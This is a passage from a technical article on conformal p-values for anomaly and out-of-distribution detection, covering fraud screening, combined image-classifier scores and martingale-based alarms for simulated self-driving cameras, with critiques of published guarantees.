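|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99 |

These are minimums, and the last row would be risky in practice. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 payments are fraudulent and all of them score above the 99 reference examples. The bank then also flags every normal payment that scores above the highest reference example, which is nine payments on average. But for about one reference set in 20, the false-alarm rate exceeds 3%. That means about 27 or more false alarms, so at least 21% of the flags are wrong. Marandon and colleagues recommend about as many reference examples as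 test inputs when enough normal data are available.

The adjusted p-values from the section on image benchmarks, which hold for the particular reference set drawn, require even more reference data. For δ = 0.1, the smallest possible Simes-adjusted p-value is about 4.6/n, so finding one fraud among 1,000 payments takes about 46,000 reference examples instead of 9,999.

A test that uses the known distribution of normal data has no such lower limit on its p-values. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) compared rank-based detection with tests built on a fully specified model. When the model was correct and anomalies were rare, the model-based test had more power, even with reference sets ten times the size of the batch. Fraud analysts seldom have a model they can trust to be correct.

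### One hundred simulated practitioners

The guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg is only marginal. Bates and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating 100 practitioners. Each had 1,000 normal points for training a detector, 1,000 more as a reference set, and 100 test sets of 1,000 points, of which 10% were outliers. Each point had 50 coordinates and was generated by adding random noise to one of a fixed set of centres, with wider noise for the outliers. Averaging the proportion of false discoveries over a practitioner's 100 test sets gave the false discovery rate for that practitioner's own data.

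At a nominal limit of 10%, the ordinary p-values kept the average rate across practitioners within the limit, but many individual practitioners exceeded it. The adjusted p-values kept at least 90% of practitioners within the limit, as guaranteed by setting δ = 0.1, but reduced power somewhat. Ordinary p-values gave most practitioners similar protection only when the reference set was very large.

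### Credit-card fraud and six other datasets

The same team then used a real credit-card dataset of 284,315 normal payments and 492 frauds, each described by 30 features. The detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that are separated from the rest after few splits. For each simulated practitioner, the team drew a new training set and a reference set of 2,000 normal payments, then tested batches of 2,000 payments, 10% of them fraudulent.

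The other datasets cover images of objects (ALOI), forest types (Cover), network intrusions (KDDCup99), mammograms, handwritten digits and space-shuttle readings. The nominal false discovery rate was 20%, with Storey's correction. "Worst tenth" is the rate that 10% of practitioners exceeded:

| Dataset | Rate, ordinary | Worst tenth, ordinary | Rate, adjusted | Worst tenth, adjusted | Power, ordinary | Power, adjusted |
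|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 0.191 | 0.228 | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| KDDCup99 | 0.194 | 0.230 | 0.131 | 0.168 | 0.754 | 0.684 |
| Shuttle | 0.196 | 0.228 | 0.163 | 0.198 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Digits | 0.202 | 0.266 | 0.052 | 0.173 | 0.417 | 0.096 |
| Mammography | 0.187 | 0.286 | 0.056 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.059 |
| Cover | 0.099 | 0.297 | 0.044 | 0.148 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ALOI | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

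With ordinary p-values, the average false discovery rate is near 20% or lower on every dataset, as the theory predicts. Unlucky practitioners do worse, but only slightly on the credit-card data, where a tenth of practitioners had more than 22.8% false discoveries. The adjustment lowers that figure to 20.2% and reduces power by seven percentage points.

On Digits, power falls from 41.7% to 9.6%. The dataset is small, and the team's split leaves about 1,120 reference examples and test sets of about 750, with 75 anomalies in each. Under the ordinary p-values, the procedure flags records that score above the whole reference set if there are at least three of them. Under the adjusted ones, it needs about 14, and an isolation forest often scores fewer digits than that above the reference set. A hospital or bank with little normal data may lose most of its detections in exchange for the stronger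 guarantee.

No p-value helps on ALOI, because the isolation forest cannot separate the anomalies from the normal images. Practically every flag was wrong, and the false discovery rate was low (2.5%) only because the procedure flagged nothing in about 97% of the test sets.

The credit-card result also depends on the artificial 10% fraud rate. In the full dataset, only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a batch of 2,000 would contain three or four frauds. With 2,000 reference examples and a nominal rate of 20%, the procedure can flag payments only if it flags at least five. Even a perfect score would find the frauds only if one or two normal payments also happened to rank above the whole reference set.

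Testing payments in groups raises power, but an investigator still has to work out which records in a flagged group are fraudulent. The team divided test sets into batches of ten, combined each batch's p-values with Fisher's test, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the batches at a nominal false discovery rate of 10%. One batch in ten was contaminated, meaning that half of its records were anomalies. On the credit-card data, this procedure detected 98.1% of contaminated batches with ordinary p-values and 97.3% with adjusted ones. On Digits, the figures were 96.8% and 81.4%. The adjustment reduced power much less than it did when records were tested individually.

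### Learning the score from the records under test

An isolation forest learns only what normal payments look like. The test payments contain examples of current fraud, but training on them carelessly would break their exchangeability with the reference set. Marandon and colleagues avoid this with a method called AdaDetect. They divide the normal data into two parts and mix one part, the reference set, with the test payments. They then train a classifier to distinguish the other part from this mixture. A payment's score is the classifier's estimated probability that the payment comes from the mixture.

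Anomalies appear only in the mixture, so they tend to get high scores. The classifier is trained without labels showing which members of the mixture are reference examples and which are test records, so the reference examples and the normal test records remain exchangeable. The p-values are still positively dependent, and Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate even if the classifier is poor.

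Mixing normal examples in with the anomalies does not distort the ideal score. Let f₀ be the density of normal records, f₁ that of anomalies and γ the share of anomalies in the mixture. A well-trained classifier ranks records by

((1 − γ)f₀ + γf₁)/f₀ = (1 − γ) + γ(f₁/f₀),

which puts them in the same order as f₁/f₀, the best possible score, for any γ above zero.

In tests with 5,000 normal records, 1,000 test records (10% of them anomalies) and α = 0.1, AdaDetect with a random forest found 85% of credit-card frauds. The isolation forest found 39%. This is lower than in the table above because it had far less training data and a stricter nominal rate. Both methods had a false discovery rate of about 9%. On the network-intrusion data, the random forest found 99% of the anomalies and the isolation forest found 56%.

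The share of anomalies found depends heavily on the classifier. On images of handwritten digits, the random forest found 3% of anomalies, while an image network found 93%. A similar network trained only on normal images found 3%, so most of the gain came from training on the mixture. But AdaDetect needs enough anomalies to learn from. At the natural fraud rate, 1,000 payments would contain about two frauds, too few to give the method much advantage.

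### Using all the data, and knowing where to look

AdaDetect still divides the normal data at random, so two analysts can flag different payments in the same file, and a dishonest one can try several splits and keep the most convenient. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, avoid the split by training on all the reference and test data together. Their method can also choose the best model for each test record. That choice makes the dependence between p-values so complicated that Benjamini–Hochberg can fail, as they show with an example.

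They therefore use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1, so large values are evidence against it. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Theirs is zero for a record that scores below a threshold T, which the data determine. Otherwise it is

(n + 1)/(1 + number of reference scores at or above T).

With 999 reference examples, nine of them at or above T, each record above T gets an e-value of 1,000/10 = 100.

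The matching procedure, e-BH, finds the largest k for which the kth largest e-value is at least m/(αk), then flags the k records with the largest e-values. With m = 1,000 records and α = 0.1, an e-value of 100 is enough if at least 100 records reach it. e-BH controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the e-values. In simulations and on a set of ordinary and malicious prompts to language models, the method had more power than the earlier ones, especially with small reference sets.

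Fraud may also cluster by hour, region or merchant, and a bank can detect more of it by flagging payments more readily where fraud is common. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, divide each p-value by a weight that is larger where anomalies seem more frequent. Unequal weights would make a normal payment at a suspicious hour look more unusual than the reference examples. So they pair every test record with an extra normal example, called its mirror, and give both the same weight. If the test record is normal, it and its mirror are equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value.

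Mirrors that beat their partners therefore show how many normal records do the same. At a cutoff t, the estimated share of false discoveries is

The ratio is (1 + number of mirrors that win with a value of at most t)/(number of test records that win with a value of at most t).

The method needs m normal examples for the mirrors in addition to the reference set. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it also needs at least 1/α flags to report any anomalies. At α = 0.1 that minimum is ten, so the method suits waves of fraud and cannot find an isolated case.

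### Bounding the share of false flags in one batch

Even the adjusted p-values control only the average proportion of false flags over future batches. A fraud team with 100 flagged payments wants to know how many of those 100 were flagged wrongly. It may also want to raise α from 0.05 to 0.1 if the first run flags too few payments, but changing the cutoff after seeing the results invalidates the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee.

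Song, Jin and Candès (2026) address both problems in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. When all the records are normal, the joint distribution of their p-values depends only on n and m, so a computer can simulate it by ranking uniform random numbers. Many such simulations give a curve G(t) that, with probability at least 1 − δ, lies above the share of normal records with p ≤ t at every t simultaneously. If the bank flags R(t) records at cutoff t, the fraction of them that are false discoveries is then at most mG(t)/R(t), with the same probability. The bank can choose t after seeing the data because the bound covers every cutoff.

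With 999 reference examples and 1,000 normal payments, ten payments have p ≤ 0.01 on average, but the number varies by chance, and the smallest limit that covers at least 90% of cases is 16. If the bank flags 100 of 1,000 payments at that cutoff, it can be 90% confident that no more than 16 are false alarms. A bound that holds at every cutoff has to be somewhat looser. In tests on simulated and real data, the simulated curves gave much tighter bounds than earlier formulas based on general inequalities.

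## Image classifiers: combining several scores for one input

The designer of an image classifier can compute dozens of scores for a single image from the network's confidence, its internal features or its response to small changes in the image. Each score detects some kinds of unusual image and misses others.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) compares scores computed from a DenseNet, a standard image network, that was trained on CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the energy score, which summarises the classifier's outputs for all classes in one number, detected 97% of LSUN photographs but only 42% of house-number images. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for the nearest class, detected 84% of LSUN photographs and 93% of house-number images. An operator who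 doesn't know what kind of unusual image will arrive therefore can't tell which score to use.

### Why adding the scores can fail

If a test adds the scores together, a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, two scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution for in-distribution images. If some unusual images raise the first score by 1 on average and lower the second by 1, the sum has the same distribution as it does for in-distribution images. A test on the sum therefore flags these unusual images no more often than ordinary ones.

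The alternative is to test each score separately and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the two p-values. At α = 0.05, this flags an image if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. For these two scores, the false-alarm rate of both methods is exactly 5%. Their detection rates depend on the shift:

| Average shift in the two scores | Test on the sum | Two separate tests |
|---|---|---|
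| (1, −1) | 5% | 17% |
| (3, −3) | 5% | 85% |
| (1, 1) | 41% | 32% |

A test on the sum has somewhat more power than separate tests when both scores rise together, but separate tests detect a large rise in either score alone.

### False alarms from several tests on one image

Testing each score separately requires stricter cutoffs, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* that if an operator flags an image whenever any of K independent p-values is at most α, the false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − α)^K. With 11 scores and α = 0.05, the rate is 43%.

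The problem also arises when a system accepts only inputs that pass every test. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) describes a filter that requires an input to pass three detectors, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, and notes that this guarantee does not cover the three combined. The filter's combined false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if the detectors always agree, to 15%, if no two ever raise a false alarm on the same input.

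Benjamini–Hochberg is not a safe fix in general, since the K scores all come from the same image and can be related in any way. It works for a batch of payments because their rank p-values are positively dependent, but the proof assumes that the normal payments are independent of each other.

For example, suppose that 5% of in-distribution images have a first p-value of at most 0.05 and a large second one. Another 5% have the reverse, and a further 5% have both p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. The remaining images have both p-values above 0.1. Each p-value can still be valid on its own, but at α = 0.1 the Benjamini–Hochberg rule flags all three groups, so its false-alarm rate is 15%.

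The Bonferroni correction flags an input if any of its K p-values is at most α/K. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α however the scores depend on each other, because the K separate chances of a false alarm add up to at most α. A rank p-value can be that small only if n + 1 ≥ K/α, so 11 scores at α = 0.01 need at least 1,099 reference images, compared with 99 for a single score. The correction is stricter than necessary when scores repeat each other. If all 11 were copies of one score, the false-alarm rate would be α/11.

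Averages of p-values can also be made valid under any dependence. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), on detecting unusual inputs to specialised language models, merges p-values from several layers with formulas that Vovk and Wang published in 2020. Each formula multiplies some kind of average by a constant. The constant is 2 for the ordinary mean and K for the minimum, which again gives the Bonferroni correction.

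### Lower thresholds for dependent scores

Magesh and colleagues keep the shape of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule but lower its thresholds. They compute a rank p-value for each of the K scores, all against the same reference images, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. The algorithm flags the image if, for any j from 1 to K, the jth smallest is at most

αj/(CK), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

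The sum of fractions, h, allows for any dependence between the scores. Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced it in 2001, and its role is easiest to see with ε = 0 and exactly uniform p-values. The K thresholds then mark off K bands, each of width α/(Kh). Suppose the rule rejects r of an image's K p-values, and we give each of them a 1/r share of the blame for the flag. A p-value in the jth band is too large to be rejected unless at least j are rejected together, so its share is at most 1/j. The expected blame for one score is therefore at most

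α/(Kh) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) = α/K,

and the K scores together contribute at most α. The argument never uses the relationship between the scores.

The other factor, 1 + ε, makes the guarantee conditional on the reference set being used. The false-alarm rate at each threshold varies between reference sets according to the Beta distribution described for image benchmarks, and a larger ε allows for more of this variation.

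The theorem requires independent reference images, and enough of them to meet the following condition. Let a_j = ⌊(n + 1)αj/(CK)⌋. For every j, a Beta(a_j, n + 1 − a_j) variable must be at most 1 + ε times its mean with probability at least 1 − δ/K². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference set, the false-alarm rate for that set is at most α. δ is divided by K² because all K thresholds have to hold for all K scores.

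With 11 scores, ε = 1 and α = δ = 0.1, this condition requires 10,629 reference images. A Bonferroni version with the same guarantee needs only 1,979, because it has one threshold per score and that threshold is higher than the smallest threshold in the original algorithm. An operator with 5,000 images could use the original algorithm with ε = 3, but raising ε from 1 to 3 halves every threshold.

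For 11 scores, h is about 3.02, so the algorithm's thresholds exceed Bonferroni's only from the fourth smallest p-value onwards. The algorithm works better for images that look moderately unusual on several scores, and Bonferroni works better for images that look extreme on just one.

### What the combined scores detected

For DenseNet, Magesh and colleagues combined nine scores: four Mahalanobis distances from different layers, four Gram scores and the energy score. A Gram score measures how far the correlations between a layer's features fall outside the range seen in training. The table gives detection rates for the CIFAR-10 network at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The majority vote flags an image if at least half of the nine scores exceed their individual thresholds.

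| Out-of-distribution images | Mahalanobis, one layer | Gram, summed over layers | Energy | Majority vote | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.0% | 90.0% | 42.4% | 83.3% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 82.8% | 80.0% | 94.9% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| LSUN | 84.1% | 81.8% | 96.9% | 83.8% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 83.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 81.7% | 94.8% | 96.3% |

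The combination beat the best single score in every row, but only slightly. Its main advantage is consistency, because the single score that performs best varies from row to row. With ResNet34, a larger version of ResNet18, the combination detected between 97.0% and 98.0% of each set.

Adding more scores did not always help. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Gram scores alone detected 78.2% of house-number images, and adding the Mahalanobis distances lowered this to 70.8%.

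The detection rates also don't show how many detections are lost by using the theorem's thresholds. The comparison fixes the measured false-alarm rate at 10%, so dividing all the thresholds by a constant doesn't change the results. An operator who uses the theorem's thresholds will usually get fewer false alarms than that, and fewer detections. The 5,000 reference images came from the networks' training dataset, so the theorem may not strictly apply to this experiment either.

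### Combining first and ranking once

A valid test needs fewer reference images if the operator first combines the K scores into one number with any fixed formula. That number is itself a score, so the operator can compute it for every reference image and for the new image, then compute a single rank p-value. The original counting argument still applies, so n + 1 ≥ 1/α is enough however large K is. Dependence between the K scores does not affect validity, because each reference image's scores depend on each other in the same way.

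The alternative is to take the cutoff for the combined statistic from a table that assumes the p-values are independent. One version of Li and colleagues' method computes a p-value from each layer of a network, combines them with Fisher's test and uses the usual chi-square cutoff. In the extreme case where 11 layers all give the same p-value, that cutoff flags any image with a p-value below 0.214, so a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 21%.

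In the reported results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a nearest-neighbour distance as the score, Fisher's test on all layers missed 7.5% of out-of-distribution images, compared with 24.1% for the last layer alone. Both figures are for a threshold that accepts about 95% of normal images. The chi-square cutoff would not generally produce that rate, so the comparison is fair only if the threshold was reset using normal images.

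The final ranking normally needs reference images that were not used to set the combining formula, which can be set using training images or a separate held-out set. One method that needs no extra split pools the new image with the n reference images, ranks all n + 1 on each score, combines each image's K ranks and then ranks the combined values. The final p-value is valid because this method treats all the images alike.

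### Reducing a whole network to one statistic

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, applied this idea to thousands of internal measurements. A convolutional network has many layers, each with many channels, and a channel produces a grid of numbers showing where some pattern appears in the image. Their method, MaSF, has four steps:

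1. Take the maximum of each channel's grid and turn it into a two-sided p-value by comparison with training images.
2. Within each layer, multiply the ith smallest of the c channel p-values by c/i and keep the lowest result. This is Simes's statistic, the lowest level at which Benjamini–Hochberg would flag any channel.
3. Turn each layer's statistic into a p-value, again using training images, and add up the layers with Fisher's formula.
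4. Rank the total among the totals of held-out images.

The first three steps can use the training images, even though the network has learned from them. The p-values from these steps may be wrong, but they only help to define the score. The last step needs images that the network has not trained on, for the same reason as in PixelDefend.

Haroush and colleagues chose the formulas by trying eight combinations. Simes within layers and Fisher across them detected 96.4% of out-of-distribution images on average, while Fisher within layers and Simes across them detected 90.1%. This suggests that an unusual image often affects only a few channels in a layer but does so in many layers. The best detector that used a single layer near the end of the network detected 64.7%.

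The 96.4% is an average over 18 tests at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with DenseNet and ResNet34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. On the same tests, summed Gram scores averaged 94.9%, and using the classifier's confidence in its top label as the score averaged 46.7%. MaSF's worst result was 83.7%, for house numbers shown to a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

To match earlier work, these tests used training images even in the last step and then set the threshold on normal test images. They therefore do not demonstrate the guarantee. A separate experiment used 800 held-out images per class as the reference set and 200 more to check the p-values, which were uniform. It excluded CIFAR-100 because that dataset has too few held-out images per class. Over the 12 remaining pairs of datasets and networks, the average detection rate was 98.1%, the same as with training images.

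MaSF compares an image only with others of one class, which raises a further problem, since nobody knows the true class of a new image. One solution is to compute a p-value for every class and use the largest, which is valid but cautious. Haroush and colleagues instead use the class that the network predicts and prove that the false-alarm rate is then at most

α × P(prediction correct) + P(prediction wrong).

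For a network with 95% accuracy and α = 0.05, the bound is 9.75%. Sorting the reference images by predicted class instead of true class would avoid the extra term, because the prediction is available for the new image too.

### Testing several versions of the same image

The scores can also come from repeated measurements of one kind. In *iDECODe*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) train a network to predict how an image has been scaled, rotated and shifted. Its error is low for familiar images and tends to be higher for unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as a score. Because the error from one transformation is noisy, they draw several transformations at random, add up the errors and rank the sum among the sums for held-out images.

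Each reference image gets its own random transformations, drawn the same way as those for the new image. The sums are therefore still exchangeable, and the p-value is uniform on its grid if there are no ties. Cancellation is less of a concern here than in the example with two normal scores, because every error should be larger for an unfamiliar image.

Detection rates for a ResNet34 trained on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, were:

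| Out-of-distribution images | 1 transformation | 5 transformations | 20 transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.1% | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| LSUN | 55.7% | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| ImageNet | 60.7% | 70.3% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.8% | 48.7% | 51.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 88.6% | almost 100% | 100% |

Most of the gain comes from the first five transformations. More repetitions reduce the noise in a score but cannot add information to it. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's confidence in its top label did about as well, at 50.5%. In a check with reference sets of 1,000 held-out images, false-alarm rates stayed within the nominal level on average.

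### Tests for individual objects

Some measurements are more useful for choosing the reference set than as part of the score. Examples are the box size and edge contact that Lee and colleagues use when testing whether a detected box covers an object of a known class.

Their simple example shows why this improves detection. Suppose the distance score averages 10 for known objects in small boxes and 0 for those in large boxes, and unknown objects average 2 higher at each size, all with a standard deviation of 1. Among boxes of the same size, the AUROC is 92%. If both sizes are equally common and share one reference set, half of all comparisons are between a small box and a large one. The small box almost always scores higher in these comparisons, so the unknown object scores higher only half the time, and the overall AUROC falls to 71%.

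The choice of reference set also affects which layer of the network looks best. On PASCAL-VOC, with a single reference set, the detector's final class outputs had an AUROC of 78.0%, compared with 74.2% for the last layer of its general-purpose feature extractor. Using separate reference sets and removing the remaining effect of size changed these figures to 76.9% for the class outputs and 93.0% for the feature extractor layer. Lee and colleagues argue that later layers serve only to separate the known classes and need not keep information about anything else. They therefore use one well-chosen layer, whereas MaSF combines all layers.

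Their method had the highest AUROC of the methods compared in all four dataset pairings for their main detector, from 91.5% to 97.5%. It did not require retraining the detector or using another model. Part of this performance may reflect differences between the datasets rather than the objects in them. When they scored boxes of empty background in one pairing, the AUROC was 73.5%, although it should have been 50%.

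Separate reference sets can also discard evidence. With a different detector on BDD100K, about a third of unknown objects touched the edge of the image, compared with 2.7% of known ones. Comparing edge boxes only with other edge boxes removes this clue, and the AUROC fell from 95.8% to 94.4%.

The guarantee covers one box at a time. If a picture contains ten known objects with independent scores, a test at the 5% level raises at least one false alarm in 40% of such pictures. A Bonferroni correction would lower the level to 0.5% per box, which requires at least 199 reference boxes in every group. On BDD100K, the two groups of largest boxes had only 68 and 97 reference boxes.

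## Simulated self-driving cars: testing a stream of camera frames

A camera on a self-driving car may produce 20 frames a second. A detector that tests each frame at the 5% level would raise about one false alarm a second on a normal road. But heavy rain lasts for many frames, so a detector can wait for several small p-values close together before raising an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos built detectors of this kind and tested them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator (*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020).

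The main test used an emergency-braking system. A neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from the camera image, and a controller uses the estimate to brake. The car starts about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h and should stop 1 to 3 m from the stopped car. The network trained only on light rain, from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100, and its average error on test images was 0.56 m. In one episode with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 m and the car crashed. The simulated rain changes only the camera image and does not make the road more slippery.

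### Two ways to score a frame

One detector uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. The network reconstructs images like those it was trained on well and other images badly, so the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction can serve as a score. The code is partly random, so the detector can reconstruct each frame N times and get N scores.

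The other detector uses a one-class network (deep support vector data description, or SVDD), which learns to map its training images close to one fixed point. Each frame gets a single score, the squared distance of its output from that point.

Both networks were trained on the same 8,160 images as the distance network. Cai and Koutsoukos collected 2,040 more images from simulations with the same settings and used them as the reference set, which avoids PixelDefend's mistake of ranking against training images. However, they compute the p-value as b/n, without the +1.

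### A running bet against uniform p-values

If the frames are normal, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A conformal martingale tests this by betting that they are not. The bet starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by

εp^(ε−1),

where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5 the factor is 0.5/√p, so p = 0.01 multiplies the bet by 5 and p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. The bet grows whenever p is below 0.25.

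The bet is fair because the factor averages exactly 1 when p is uniform:

∫ εp^(ε−1) dp = 1, over p from 0 to 1.

If the p-values are also independent, no stopping rule can raise the average value of the bet above 1. If an operator stops as soon as the bet reaches 20, the chance of ever reaching 20, multiplied by 20, cannot exceed 1, so that chance is at most 5%. In general, by Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair bet ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

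Cai and Koutsoukos don't choose a value of ε. They average the bet over all values from 0 to 1, which gives the simple mixture martingale:

M = ∫ (εp₁^(ε−1) × εp₂^(ε−1) × … × εp_N^(ε−1)) dε.

According to *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), researchers first used conformal martingales to test exchangeability in 2003. Hennhöfer and colleagues include the power and mixture versions in their software and recommend them for detecting a change in a stream, to complement tests of single inputs.

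The missing +1 matters more here than in a single test. When b = 0, b/n is zero and the bet becomes infinite, and the published algorithm has no step to prevent this. A normal frame ranks above all 2,040 reference frames, giving b = 0, about once in 2,041 frames, or once every 102 seconds at 20 frames a second. With the +1, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,041, which multiplies the bet by about 23 at ε = 0.5.

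### The sliding window and the alarm

A bet that runs for a long time usually loses most of its value before an unusual frame arrives. Its average stays at 1 only because of rare large wins. At ε = 0.5, a typical run of 100 normal frames shrinks the bet to about 4 billionths. It then needs 14 frames in a row with p = 0.01 to reach 20, whereas a new bet needs only two.

The one-class detector avoids this with a sliding window. At each frame, it computes M from only the last N p-values and raises an alarm if log M exceeds a threshold. The window limits how much past frames can raise or lower M, but Ville's inequality no longer applies, because it covers one continuous bet and the detector starts a new bet at every frame. The detector will therefore eventually raise a false alarm if the car drives for long enough.

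The autoencoder needs no window, because it gets N p-values from each frame. It instead adds up the evidence over time with a procedure called CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log M_(t−1) − d).

Subtracting the constant d at each frame lowers the total S during normal driving, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. For N = 10, one setting has d = 6 and a threshold of 156. If log M jumps to 26 and stays there, S rises by 20 per frame and passes the threshold after eight frames.

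### Two hundred braking episodes

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 episodes. In 108 of them the rain stayed below 20, and in the other 92 it rose above 20. They tried two settings for each N. The table gives the one with fewer false alarms, or the faster one if they tied:

| Detector | N | False alarms in 108 normal episodes | Average delay | Median computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
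| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 | 0.99 s | 18.7 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 0.93 s | 37.4 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 | 0.92 s | 75.2 ms |
| One-class | 5 | 1 | 1.04 s | 2.2 ms |
| One-class | 10 | 0 | 0.89 s | 2.2 ms |
| One-class | 20 | 0 | 0.66 s | 2.2 ms |

No setting missed any of the 92 rainy episodes or gave more than two false alarms. A one-second delay is long for a car that covers 25 to 28 m in that time, but it includes time when the images had hardly changed. The rain increased by only 0.1 to 0.5 units per frame, so after 18 frames it was 2 to 9 units above the limit.

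A new frame arrives every 50 ms, so the autoencoder with N = 20 is too slow for this system, although the paper describes the computing times as much shorter than the time between frames. The one-class detector is fast enough at every N and had the shortest delay.

The false-alarm counts are encouraging but come from little driving, since each episode lasts about seven seconds. With no false alarms in 108 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7% per episode at 95% confidence, or about 14 false alarms an hour. The thresholds also came from a search, apparently over the same episodes.

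### Lines painted on the road

The second experiment used a controller that steers, accelerates and brakes directly from the camera image. An attacker can make the car leave its path by painting two black lines on the road. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 episodes with the lines in different positions. The car crashed in 69 episodes, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 105.

The paper reports no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a detector that always raised an alarm would have had the same success. The reference set was also weaker because its 127 images were chosen at random from the same 633 as the training images. Many reference images therefore probably had near-duplicates in the training set, which tends to raise the false-alarm rate on a new drive. As with PixelDefend, the attacker was not trying to evade the detector, and the paper leaves attacks on both systems at once to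 future work.

The group later extended the autoencoder in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020). They trained it jointly with the distance network, so that the redrawn image depends on the estimated distance. If the estimate is wrong, the redrawn image should match the real one poorly. Their attack changes pixels slightly to push the estimate towards 100 m even when the obstacle is close.

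Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, weight the error at each pixel by that pixel's influence on the distance estimate. This addresses another weakness of the original study, in which the bet rose during one normal episode because the autoencoder badly redrew a speed-limit sign, which was irrelevant to the distance to the car ahead. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the autoencoder's code to identify what has changed. If the cause is rain, for example, the car can switch from its camera to radar.

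### Neighbouring frames are not exchangeable with the reference set

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive frames are correlated, and that a bet over a long sequence would keep growing even on normal frames. They argue that a short window is safe because the scene barely changes within it, so the frames differ mainly by random noise and are approximately exchangeable.

That makes the frames exchangeable with each other, but the test also requires them to be exchangeable with the reference frames. Twenty nearly identical pictures of a road sign can be reordered freely, but they all get high scores, which 20 random reference frames would almost never do.

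A normal run lasts about 140 frames, so 2,040 reference frames could come from as few as 15 runs. Suppose light rain stayed constant within each run but varied between runs, and the score depended mainly on rain. A new normal run would have a 1 in 16 chance of being the rainiest of the 16, and nearly all its frames would then score above nearly all the reference frames. The false-alarm rate for a single frame could still be correct when averaged over runs, but the small p-values would all fall in a few runs, where the bet multiplies them.

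Dependence between frames is the most likely explanation for one false alarm in the published results. With N = 20, the one-class detector gave this alarm at a threshold of 16, which is apparently on a natural-log scale, as in the paper's plots. If the p-values in a window were independent and uniform, M would average 1, and its chance of exceeding e¹⁶ would be at most 1 in 8.9 million. The 108 normal episodes contain about 15,000 windows, so the chance of even one false alarm would be below 0.2%. Raising the threshold to 17 removed the alarm, so an infinite bet was not the cause.

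### Ten p-values from one frame

A more direct problem is that the autoencoder's p-values are not independent. The N redrawn images all come from the same frame, so if that frame is hard to redraw, all N errors are large. The paper nevertheless treats the images as independent samples and concludes that their p-values are independent and uniform.

In the extreme case, the N p-values are identical. One normal frame in 20 has a p-value of 0.05 or less. With ε = 0.5 and N = 10, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the bet by 2.236 ten times, which gives 3,125. The bet should reach 20 on at most 5% of normal frames, but it would do so on 13.7% of them, and increasing N would raise that percentage. Tuning the CUSUM constant and threshold on normal episodes can compensate, but the martingale then provides no guarantee.

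A valid alternative is to add up the N errors and rank only the total, as Kaur and colleagues do with random transformations.

### A fixed reference set is wrong in the same direction for ever

Even if the frames were independent, a long-running bet against a fixed reference set would not be fair. As with the payments, if the reference scores happen to be low, every normal input looks too unusual. This error is harmless in a single test, but it accumulates as the bet continues.

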